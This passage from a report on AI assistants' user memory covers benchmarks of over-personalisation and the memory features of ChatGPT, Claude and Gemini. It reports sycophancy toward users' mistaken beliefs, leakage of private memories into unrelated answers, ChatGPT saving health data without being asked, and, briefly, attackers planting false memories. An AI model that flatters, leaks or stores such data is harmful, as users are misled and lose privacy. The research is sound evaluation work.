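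### Memories that the question didn't call for

An agent can also bring irrelevant facts about the user into its answers. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) call this over-personalisation and identify three forms: irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). They built 1,700 test items from the LoCoMo conversations, treating one speaker in each as the user and the other as the assistant.

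Some of the 418 irrelevance items are plainly unrelated to the user's interests, such as a question about web protocols from somebody who mostly discusses cooking. Others, called "baiting" items, only sound related. The 400 sycophancy items contain a false fact, a one-sided moral claim or a memory of something that never came up. The other 882 items test repetition by having the agent answer several related questions. Its score is $1 - \bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of its answers.

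Hu and colleagues compared six language models with and without memory, testing four kinds of memory on each model. The table gives some results for GPT-4o-mini. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means less over-personalisation, except in the last column, which shows the percentage of LoCoMo recall questions answered correctly.

| Memory | Unrelated questions | Repetition | False facts | Overall | LoCoMo recall |
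|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 83.1 | – |
| Plain retrieval | 77.6 | 63.3 | 38.6 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 56.0 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 54.0 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 56.8 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 54.7 | 39.2 | 41.9 | 77.9 |

Memory lowered every model's overall score, by 26 to 61 per cent. Part of this drop is built into the comparison, because an agent that knows nothing about the user can't bring up her hobbies. The repetition score also penalises some behaviour that users would want, such as avoiding meat in all three answers when Hanna asks three questions about restaurants. The drop on false facts is harder to explain this way, because memory roughly halved the model's resistance to claims it could have checked against its own knowledge.

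The analysis points to two main causes. The memory systems nearly always return something, even when nothing they hold fits the question. The models also give more than twice as much attention to each token of memory as to each token of the question. A stricter search would not filter out the memories retrieved for the baiting items, because those memories are close to the question in meaning.

In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) credit OP-Bench with Self-ReCheck, a method that filters out memories a reply doesn't need. Hu and colleagues report results for five existing methods. Three prompt the model to judge the memories before answering, and two condense the memories. The methods that helped most raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20 per cent but lowered LoCoMo scores by up to 8.5 per cent. Those that left recall intact raised OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7 per cent.

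Better recall didn't always bring more intrusion, though. MemOS recalled far more than MemU and scored slightly better on OP-Bench. (Mem0's 6.1 per cent on LoCoMo is so far below its maker's own figure that somebody probably set it up wrongly.)

PersonaMem-v3, by Jiang and colleagues, tests similar failures and one that OP-Bench does not, in which the agent mentions something private in front of the wrong people.

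### Does the profile or the conversation make a model agreeable?

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations to test how past conversations with a user affect sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Each account ended by asking whether the writer was. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint at any fault.

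Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation, and with a memory profile that a model distilled from that conversation. The first column gives the percentage of sycophantic replies without context, and the others give the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | No context | With the conversation | With the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
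| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | No significant change | No significant change |

The stored profile was the main cause of the worse answers in three of the five models, but in Llama the cause was the long conversation. Chats that contained nothing about the student raised Llama's sycophancy by 15 points, so length alone seems to make it more sycophantic. However, the researchers had to exclude 38 per cent of Llama's conversations because it produced gibberish.

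The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, but the conversation did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than what the profile said about the student. Akbulut and colleagues suspect something similar about the chatbots in their five-day trial. If they are right, a developer could remove much of the flattery by rewording a prompt, without deleting any information the agent has stored.

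Jain and colleagues also tested whether models mirror a user's politics. The students rated how closely explanations of ten policy topics reflected their own views. Some explanations were written with the student's conversation as context and some without. The conversation made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model could guess the student's politics from it. A very accurate guess was associated with a rise of about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25 for GPT 4.1 Mini on a four-point scale, compared with no guess. The students didn't rate explanations written from a stored profile, so the study doesn't show whether a profile would make the mirroring worse.

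Extracting facts from conversations may add to the problem. According to Ning and colleagues, earlier work found that extraction that loses information can preserve and amplify a user's mistaken belief. Keeping the assistant's side of the conversation, or summarising the conversation instead of extracting separate facts, substantially reduced the effect. In Hanna's case, extraction could keep the note "believes that honey cures hay fever" but drop the assistant's explanation of why it probably doesn't.

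### Facts, evidence and old preferences

In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven memory systems on questions that, unlike requests for personal advice, mostly have known correct answers. In one task, the user's history contains a common misconception, such as that the Great Wall is visible from space, and a neutral factual question follows. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74 per cent of these questions correctly without memory and between 56 and 63 per cent with the memory systems. The share of answers that followed the user's belief rose from 19 per cent to between 32 and 43 per cent.

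The same benchmark has a task like Hanna's return to fish, where a newer preference has replaced an older one. DeepSeek followed the outdated preference 16 per cent of the time when it read the whole dialogue, 41 per cent with Mem0 and 49 per cent with the LightMem system. Some errors occurred even when retrieval worked. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the A-Mem system found both the old and the new preference in 99 per cent of cases, but the model answered only 24 per cent correctly.

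Correct memories can mislead too. Ning and colleagues found that on test questions where the retrieved memories were accurate and relevant, adding them cut accuracy from 96.0 to 77.3 per cent. Every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. In their example, the user is a cardiologist, which should affect how technically the assistant explains a new treatment guideline but should not sway its choice of treatment against the patient's evidence. Their system, MemAdapter, therefore has the model imagine different tasks in which each memory might come up and note what the memory could justify in each. It then writes an instruction for the current request that limits what the memory may influence.

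*PersistBench* reports the most alarming figures. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97 per cent for sycophancy and 53 per cent for leaking memories into unrelated subjects. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any one of three replies went wrong, so these rates don't estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.2 leaked memories in 4 per cent of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 60 per cent.

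### Treating a person as a type

A profile can distort an answer even if it contains no preferences. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. In one item, the model has to say what Kevin most likely feels when he unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted. The expected answer is joy. Kevin isn't the user, so the user's profile should make no difference.

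Adding a user profile changed the scores of 11 of the models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9 per cent with no profile, 80.1 with the profile of a wealthy, well-connected user and 77.4 with that of a user facing poverty or other barriers. Having any profile lowered scores by much more than the gap between the two kinds of user, which was about one to five points in the six strong models that did better for advantaged users. One small model, Qwen2.5 7B, did better for disadvantaged users.

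Biases by religion, age and gender also differed between models, so a developer can't assume that a bias found in one model will appear in another. DeepSeek-R1 did better for Christian users than for Muslim users, while the small Qwen 3 model did much better for Muslim and non-binary users.

Demographic labels seem to be the worst thing to store, as the ratings in *PRISM-X* suggested. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that such profiles pushed answers towards a group pattern and away from the individual, with GPT-5.1 giving homogenised answers 80.8 per cent of the time. Real conversation history partly offset this. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers added "memories" of the user's values taken from survey data, and homogenisation rose from 81.4 to 93.3 per cent. Notes about values can evidently have the same effect as demographic labels. Hanna's last three choices would be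 a better guide to where she likes to drink than the label "Leeds".

### When one kind of record passes for another

An agent that stores "Hanna has hay fever" because of a draft email has turned an event into a fact. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, call this kind of mixing contamination, and add rules for behaviour as a third kind of record. In their example, the fact is that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, the event is that the user's friend took it for a headache and felt better, and the rule is to suggest common painkillers for headaches. When the user has a headache and asks whether to take ibuprofen, a similarity search may return the event and the rule but rank the asthma warning too low.

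An analysis of wrong answers on LoCoMo found that when the agent answered a question the conversation couldn't settle, 97.7 per cent of the errors came from what it had written to memory. When the answer was available and the agent got it wrong, 63.8 per cent of the errors came from retrieval. Interference between kinds of record contributed to 67 per cent of the first group of errors and 56 per cent of the second.

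MemGuard has a language model split each conversation into small records, label each one as a fact, event or rule, and check once for anything it missed. Each kind has its own store, and a new record can update only records of its own kind, so the friend's headache can never overwrite the asthma warning. A graph links related records across the stores. When a request arrives, the model estimates how useful each kind will be and divides the 20 places in the prompt accordingly. The system then follows the links to bring in related records and ranks the results again.

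On HaluMem, MemGuard captured 90.5 per cent of the facts it should have stored, compared with 74.1 per cent for MemOS, the next best system. Its notes were 89.5 per cent accurate, compared with 61.9 per cent for the next best system. Ha and colleagues call the comparison conservative because MemGuard ran on GPT-4.1-mini and the other systems on the stronger GPT-4o. But when they ran MemGuard on GPT-4o, using a fifth of the data, its notes were 74.5 per cent accurate, which cuts the lead by more than half. Despite its better notes, MemGuard answered 59.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent for MemOS.

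The clearest benefit was in declining to answer. On LoCoMo questions with false premises, MemGuard scored 89.5 per cent and A-Mem 68.8.

Labels alone made answers worse. On PerLTQA, a test of questions about personal histories, a single shared store scored 76.3 per cent. Separate stores lowered the score to 69.7, dividing the places by kind raised it to 74.2, and adding links between stores raised it to 79.4. With all of these changes, writing ten records takes 17.8 seconds, compared with 0.2 for MemOS.

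This method also depends on the first label being correct. If the model files the hay fever as a fact, the error will persist in the separate store. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) proposes a different tag that would help here, marking whether the user stated something, the model inferred it from evidence it can point to, or the model has no evidence for it. Neither kind of label would stop the model from applying Hanna's preference for short answers to the letter to the lawyer, because the preference is hers, correctly recorded and current.

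### Using preferences more and misusing them more

Many of the measures that help an agent act on its records only encourage it to use them more. A developer who tuned an agent only on PrefEval, which never calls for ignoring a preference, could easily end up with an agent that applies a user's liking for emojis to letters to the bank.

Several benchmarks measure both whether models use memories where they don't belong and whether they fail to use memories they need. BenchPreS does so by testing the same preferences in different letters. OP-Bench pairs its scores with LoCoMo, although LoCoMo tests only recall. *PersistBench* includes 100 cases in which the memory is needed. On that benchmark, GPT-5.2 seldom leaked memories but failed to use a needed one 23 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 2 per cent of the time but leaked in 18 per cent of cases. Gemini 3 Pro used needed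 memories almost as reliably as Claude but leaked three times as often, so a model that leaks more does not necessarily use needed memories more reliably.

Simple fixes that reduce the misuse of memory mostly make an agent worse at using memory when it should. When the *PersistBench* researchers raised the similarity a memory needed to enter the prompt, leakage fell from 50 per cent to zero and sycophancy from 88 to 14 per cent. But failures to use a needed memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent, which is nearly the same as having no memory. Xiang and colleagues added a general warning to use memory only when appropriate. Models became better at following evidence that contradicted a memory, with a gain of 32 points when they read the whole dialogue, but scores on legitimate personalisation fell by 13 to 21 points. Asking the model "Are you sure?" was worse still, lowering average scores by 10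 to 28 points.

Switching the memory off can also make answers less safe. The same advice on a dose of medicine may be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *Personalization Meets Safety* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation across seven sensitive subjects in which information about the user raised safety scores by 43.2 per cent.

Prompts that set conditions for using memories did better than prompts that only urged caution. The best prompt on *PersistBench* has the model sort memories into directly relevant, relevant as background and irrelevant, and forbids it to treat the user's opinions as fact. No other prompt tested beat it on both avoiding misuse of memories and using them when they help. However, an optimiser wrote it using examples from the benchmark, so part of its advantage may not carry over to other conversations. The prompt of *Reglos* (2026), a memory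 agent, similarly bars outdated preferences, other people's preferences and guesses from stereotypes, but it also instructs the model to prefer a reply grounded in a specific detail about the user. That instruction suits Hanna's question about dinner but probably not her letter to the lawyer.

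## What do deployed assistants keep, and what can the user control?

Hanna can usually read and delete some of the records a commercial assistant keeps about her, but she seldom sees everything the company holds. She also can't rewrite the instructions that tell the assistant how to use those records. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each keep several kinds of record, and all three have changed considerably since their memory features launched.

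### From a list of notes to a summary

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a flat list of short notes called "saved memories". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the assistant wrote these only during conversations, relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember a trip, and let the notes go out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and collects what may be useful later. The version released in June 2026 builds the memory mainly from this process and revises it over time. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went there in July 2026. ChatGPT has in effect moved from a list of extracted facts towards a profile derived from the chat log.

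OpenAI reports that the new version does better than earlier ones on the company's own tests of recalling facts, following preferences and staying current over time. It describes the process only in outline and doesn't disclose whether each new summary is written from the chats or from the previous summary. The choice could make a large difference, given how much repeated rewriting distorted the notes in *Memory Is a Derivation*.

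The summary Hanna can read is also only part of the record. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, uploaded files and connected accounts such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region. The summary can leave out details from any of them. A "Sources" list may appear under a reply with some of the material used to write it, but OpenAI cautions that this list can be incomplete too.

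### Short files that the user can edit

Claude moved almost the other way, from one summary to separate notes. In the older design, which Anthropic still offers on Enterprise plans, a model condenses the user's chats into a single summary every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that, in the current design, Claude saves facts during a chat and sorts them by topic into short files. If a user mentions moving to Lisbon, Claude can use that fact in the next conversation. Users can open, correct or delete any file.

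This resembles the text files that did best on StructMemEval, where the model also decided what went into each one. Anthropic doesn't disclose how Claude decides what to save, or whether every file goes into every prompt. On paid plans, Claude can also search the user's old chats, and the search appears in the conversation as a tool call. Much like MemGPT, this combines a small edited record with a searchable log.

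By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. A user can switch this storage on, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves sensitive information. It never saves government ID numbers or immigration status, even on request. With the default setting, Hanna's hay fever should stay out of the record, which avoids a doubtful entry taken from a draft email. If the hay fever is real, though, Claude will have no record of it in May, when a meadow would be a bad place for her picnic. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the same reason for switching the setting on, using the example of a gluten allergy and a week's recipes.

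### Email and photos as sources

Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, an older help page, describes a list of facts that users type in or ask Gemini to remember, such as a wish for vegetarian recipes. In 2025, Google also began letting Gemini draw on past chats, starting with subscribers. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that free users were getting this feature everywhere except Europe. Subscribers in the United States can also connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and their search history, which Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes as off by default.

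Until November 2026, users had no single place to see the personal details Gemini kept about them. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a new page that sorts these details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and includes a history of changes. Google refers to "personalised insights" generated from chats but doesn't explain how Gemini generates them. They are evidently more than excerpts, because when Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, asked Gemini in Afrikaans to remember two cats, the fact appeared in the summary in English.

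The table compares personal accounts, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. None of the three companies explains whether what users see relies on a knowledge graph or a preference vector.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default setting | Not stated | Memory on, sensitive topics off | Saving of chats on for adults, connected apps off |
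| Health facts from chats | Can enter memory | Only if the user opts in | Can shape later replies |
| After the user deletes a chat | A saved memory from it can remain | Notes from it remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise replies |
| Session without memory | Temporary chat, with the "Unpersonalized" option | Incognito chat | Temporary chat, which Google keeps for 72 hours |

ChatGPT's temporary chats never add to memory, but they can read what is already there unless the user chooses otherwise before starting.

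Other switches also do less, or more, than their names suggest. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes a subject come up less often but doesn't delete the source. Turning ChatGPT's memory off doesn't delete the chats, so if Hanna turns it back on, the assistant may build new memories from the same conversations. Claude has separate options for pausing and resetting memory. It never adds conversations held during a pause to memory, and a reset permanently deletes everything stored there.

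Memory is easiest to export from Claude, which includes it in the user's data export and has an experimental feature for moving it to and from other assistants. Notes and files are well suited to such transfers because any model can read them.

### Who decides what to remember?

Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 saved memories and found that ChatGPT had started all but 84 (4 per cent) on its own. Those 84 followed messages with wording such as "remember", "save" or "forget", and only 25 people had ever made such a request. OpenAI's account of saved memories, which refers to strong cues, suggests instead that users mostly asked for them.

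Matching words will miss some requests, so the true share is probably a little higher. The data also come from conversations, so they don't count people who deleted entries on the settings page. But people who rarely ask for a memory may not know when one appears, and the newer background process depends even less on their asking.

ChatGPT also saved some information against OpenAI's stated policy of not storing sensitive information, such as health, unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label the memories using definitions from European data-protection law, and it marked 28 per cent as containing personal data and 7 per cent as containing data from the law's specially protected categories. The memories of 35 per cent of participants contained health information. These figures are rough because, on a sample, GPT-4o's labels matched the human annotators' only 74 per cent of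 the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time.

Dash and colleagues also trained open models to reword a question before anything reaches the record, so that it reveals less about the person asking. More than 94 per cent of the reworded questions prevented the sensitive inference while staying close to the original meaning. Hanna, for example, could have asked for a polite email declining a picnic without mentioning the sneezing. Leaving out such details works less well for a question about which antihistamine to take.

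### Deleting the hay fever

Suppose Hanna decides in October that she doesn't want an assistant to know about the hay fever. She deletes the 21 March chat in which she asked for help with the email.

The message disappears from Hanna's ChatGPT history, but a saved memory that she has hay fever can remain because ChatGPT stores it separately. OpenAI tells users to delete both, then remove the information from the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. If Hanna sent the email from a connected Gmail account, the same sentence is still in her sent mail. OpenAI may also keep logs of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days.

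In Gemini, too, a fact from an email can return after the user removes it. Google tells users to delete every chat that contains the fact and disconnect the app it came from, since either one could supply it again. If Hanna deletes the email itself, Gemini's replies may take days to change.

Claude's newer design made this kind of deletion less automatic. Under the old one, when a user deleted a conversation, its contents dropped out of the summary within a day. Now the notes stay until the user deletes them too, probably because each note is a separate file written during a chat, whereas a model regularly rebuilt the old summary from the surviving chats. Claude can now use Hanna's move to Lisbon at once, but to remove it she has to delete both the conversation and the note.

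The same problem arises in any system that derives one record from another. The March email might have produced a session summary, a triple in a graph, a line in a profile and an embedding of each. To remove them all, a system must track which messages each record came from. Let $S(d)$ be the set of messages used to produce a derived record $d$. When the user deletes message $m$, the system looks up every $d$ with $m \in S(d)$. If $S(d)$ contains only $m$, the system deletes $d$. Otherwise, it rewrites $d$ from the remaining messages.

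What the system should delete depends on what Hanna meant. If she also asked about antihistamines in May, the assistant has two sources for her hay fever, and deleting the email should leave the fact in place. If she wants the assistant to forget her hay fever, the system has to trace the fact back to every message that supports it and remove or mask those messages as well.

Zep and PGMem keep links of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues describe other systems that do, such as LiCoMemory, which attaches each new fact to the turn, session or passage it came from, and GAAMA, which keeps the original turns beneath its facts and reflections. They caution that links make a later correction possible but don't guarantee it, and that a claim in a profile can stay active after the conversation it came from is gone. They consider it an open question how reliably any of these systems carries a deletion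 through to everything derived from the deleted material.

Summaries are the hardest written records to remove a fact from. When a system merges an old summary into a new one, as MemGPT does, a detail the user has deleted, such as their hay fever, may survive as half a sentence with no record of which message it came from. The safe remedy is to rewrite the summary from the remaining messages, which requires the system to keep them.

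Vectors are even harder for users to control, including those not shaped by feedback as they are in VARS. HyperMem, for example, blends the embeddings of facts in the same group, so if a user removes a fact about hay fever, the embedding of a picnic in that group could keep a trace of it until the system recomputes the group.

Some designs that protect accuracy make deletion harder. Mem0 now only adds notes, and Kumiho can still return an old version of a record on request. Nguyen and colleagues therefore separate forgetting, which makes a memory less likely to come up, from deleting, which changes what the system stores. By that distinction, "Don't mention this again" counts as forgetting. A version history can help Hanna find out why the assistant recommended a steakhouse, but it also keeps the record of her hay fever when she wants it deleted.

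After Ellis told Gemini to remove the two cats from its memory, it could no longer answer how many cats there were, though it still retained the fact that Ellis had changed something about cats. That hardly matters for cats, but a record that Hanna removed something about her health would still reveal a good deal.

Information in the user record can also end up in the model. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left that setting on. Google also trains its models on saved activity, and saves it by default for adults. This training doesn't personalise the model, since every user gets the same weights, but deleting a note won't undo training that has already happened.

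### When a stored fact leaves the conversation

An assistant that acts for its user has to share information about her. When ChatGPT searches the web, it may include remembered details such as her location or diet in the query, so a restaurant search can reveal to the search service that she doesn't eat meat. Gemini gives outside services whatever information a task requires, which can include her name, her address or things she considers sensitive. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes, including sharing data with third parties unexpectedly. Before making a phone call on an eligible Pixel phone, Gemini asks the user to confirm what it will reveal. This is a sensible safeguard, but people who use the feature often will probably stop reading the confirmations.

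Luo and colleagues describe retrieval itself as a route for leaks, because it copies private records into the prompt, where someone who probes the model cleverly enough may extract them. Hanna may not want her landlord's lawyer to know about her hay fever, but an agent that drafts her letters to the lawyer has the hay fever record and the correspondence in the same prompt. Outside content can also corrupt stored records. For example, an attacker can plant a false memory that goes unnoticed until a related request retrieves it.

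A simple defence is to keep separate records for separate parts of life. Each project in Claude has its own memory, and ChatGPT has a setting that limits memory to one project. If Hanna keeps the lease in its own project, a note about her health from an ordinary chat shouldn't reach the letter. But she has to set this up herself, and she loses the benefit of shared memory when the two subjects are related.

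On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, memory is off until the organisation's owner enables it. Owners can't view or edit an individual's memories in the product, but Anthropic states that administrators can export all memory under the organisation's retention rules. Those exports include incognito chats, so these chats aren't private from the employer.

### Rights under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. A note, triple or vector stored under Hanna's account should therefore count as personal data, as the email does, whether she wrote it or a model inferred it. The regulation gives her the right to a copy of her data, which is how the participants in Dash and colleagues' study obtained theirs. She can also have inaccurate data corrected, object to some uses and, in certain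 circumstances, have data erased. Health data is in a special category that a company may process only under an exception such as explicit consent.

A company also needs a legal basis for each use of the data. Google relies on consent for Memory, and the user can withdraw it at any time. But in the same notice, Google relies on legitimate interests, which don't require consent, for using past conversations to give more relevant answers. The two uses sound much the same, and the notice doesn't clearly distinguish them.

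Erasure also has practical limits. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their account activity, because Google has already unlinked the chat from the account. This partly protects Hanna's identity, but it also means she can't have the email deleted from the reviewed chats, and the email may well contain her name.

Users can correct what Gemini holds about them by sending a request through Google's help centre or, if they are eligible, by editing the memory summary. Editing the summary is far quicker, but Google officially offers it only to subscribers in the United States, where the GDPR generally doesn't protect them. Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country, without disguising the location, and couldn't tell whether Google had intended that. Hanna, who is in Lisbon, has a legal right to correct the hay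 fever record, but she can't be sure the summary page will be available when she looks for it.
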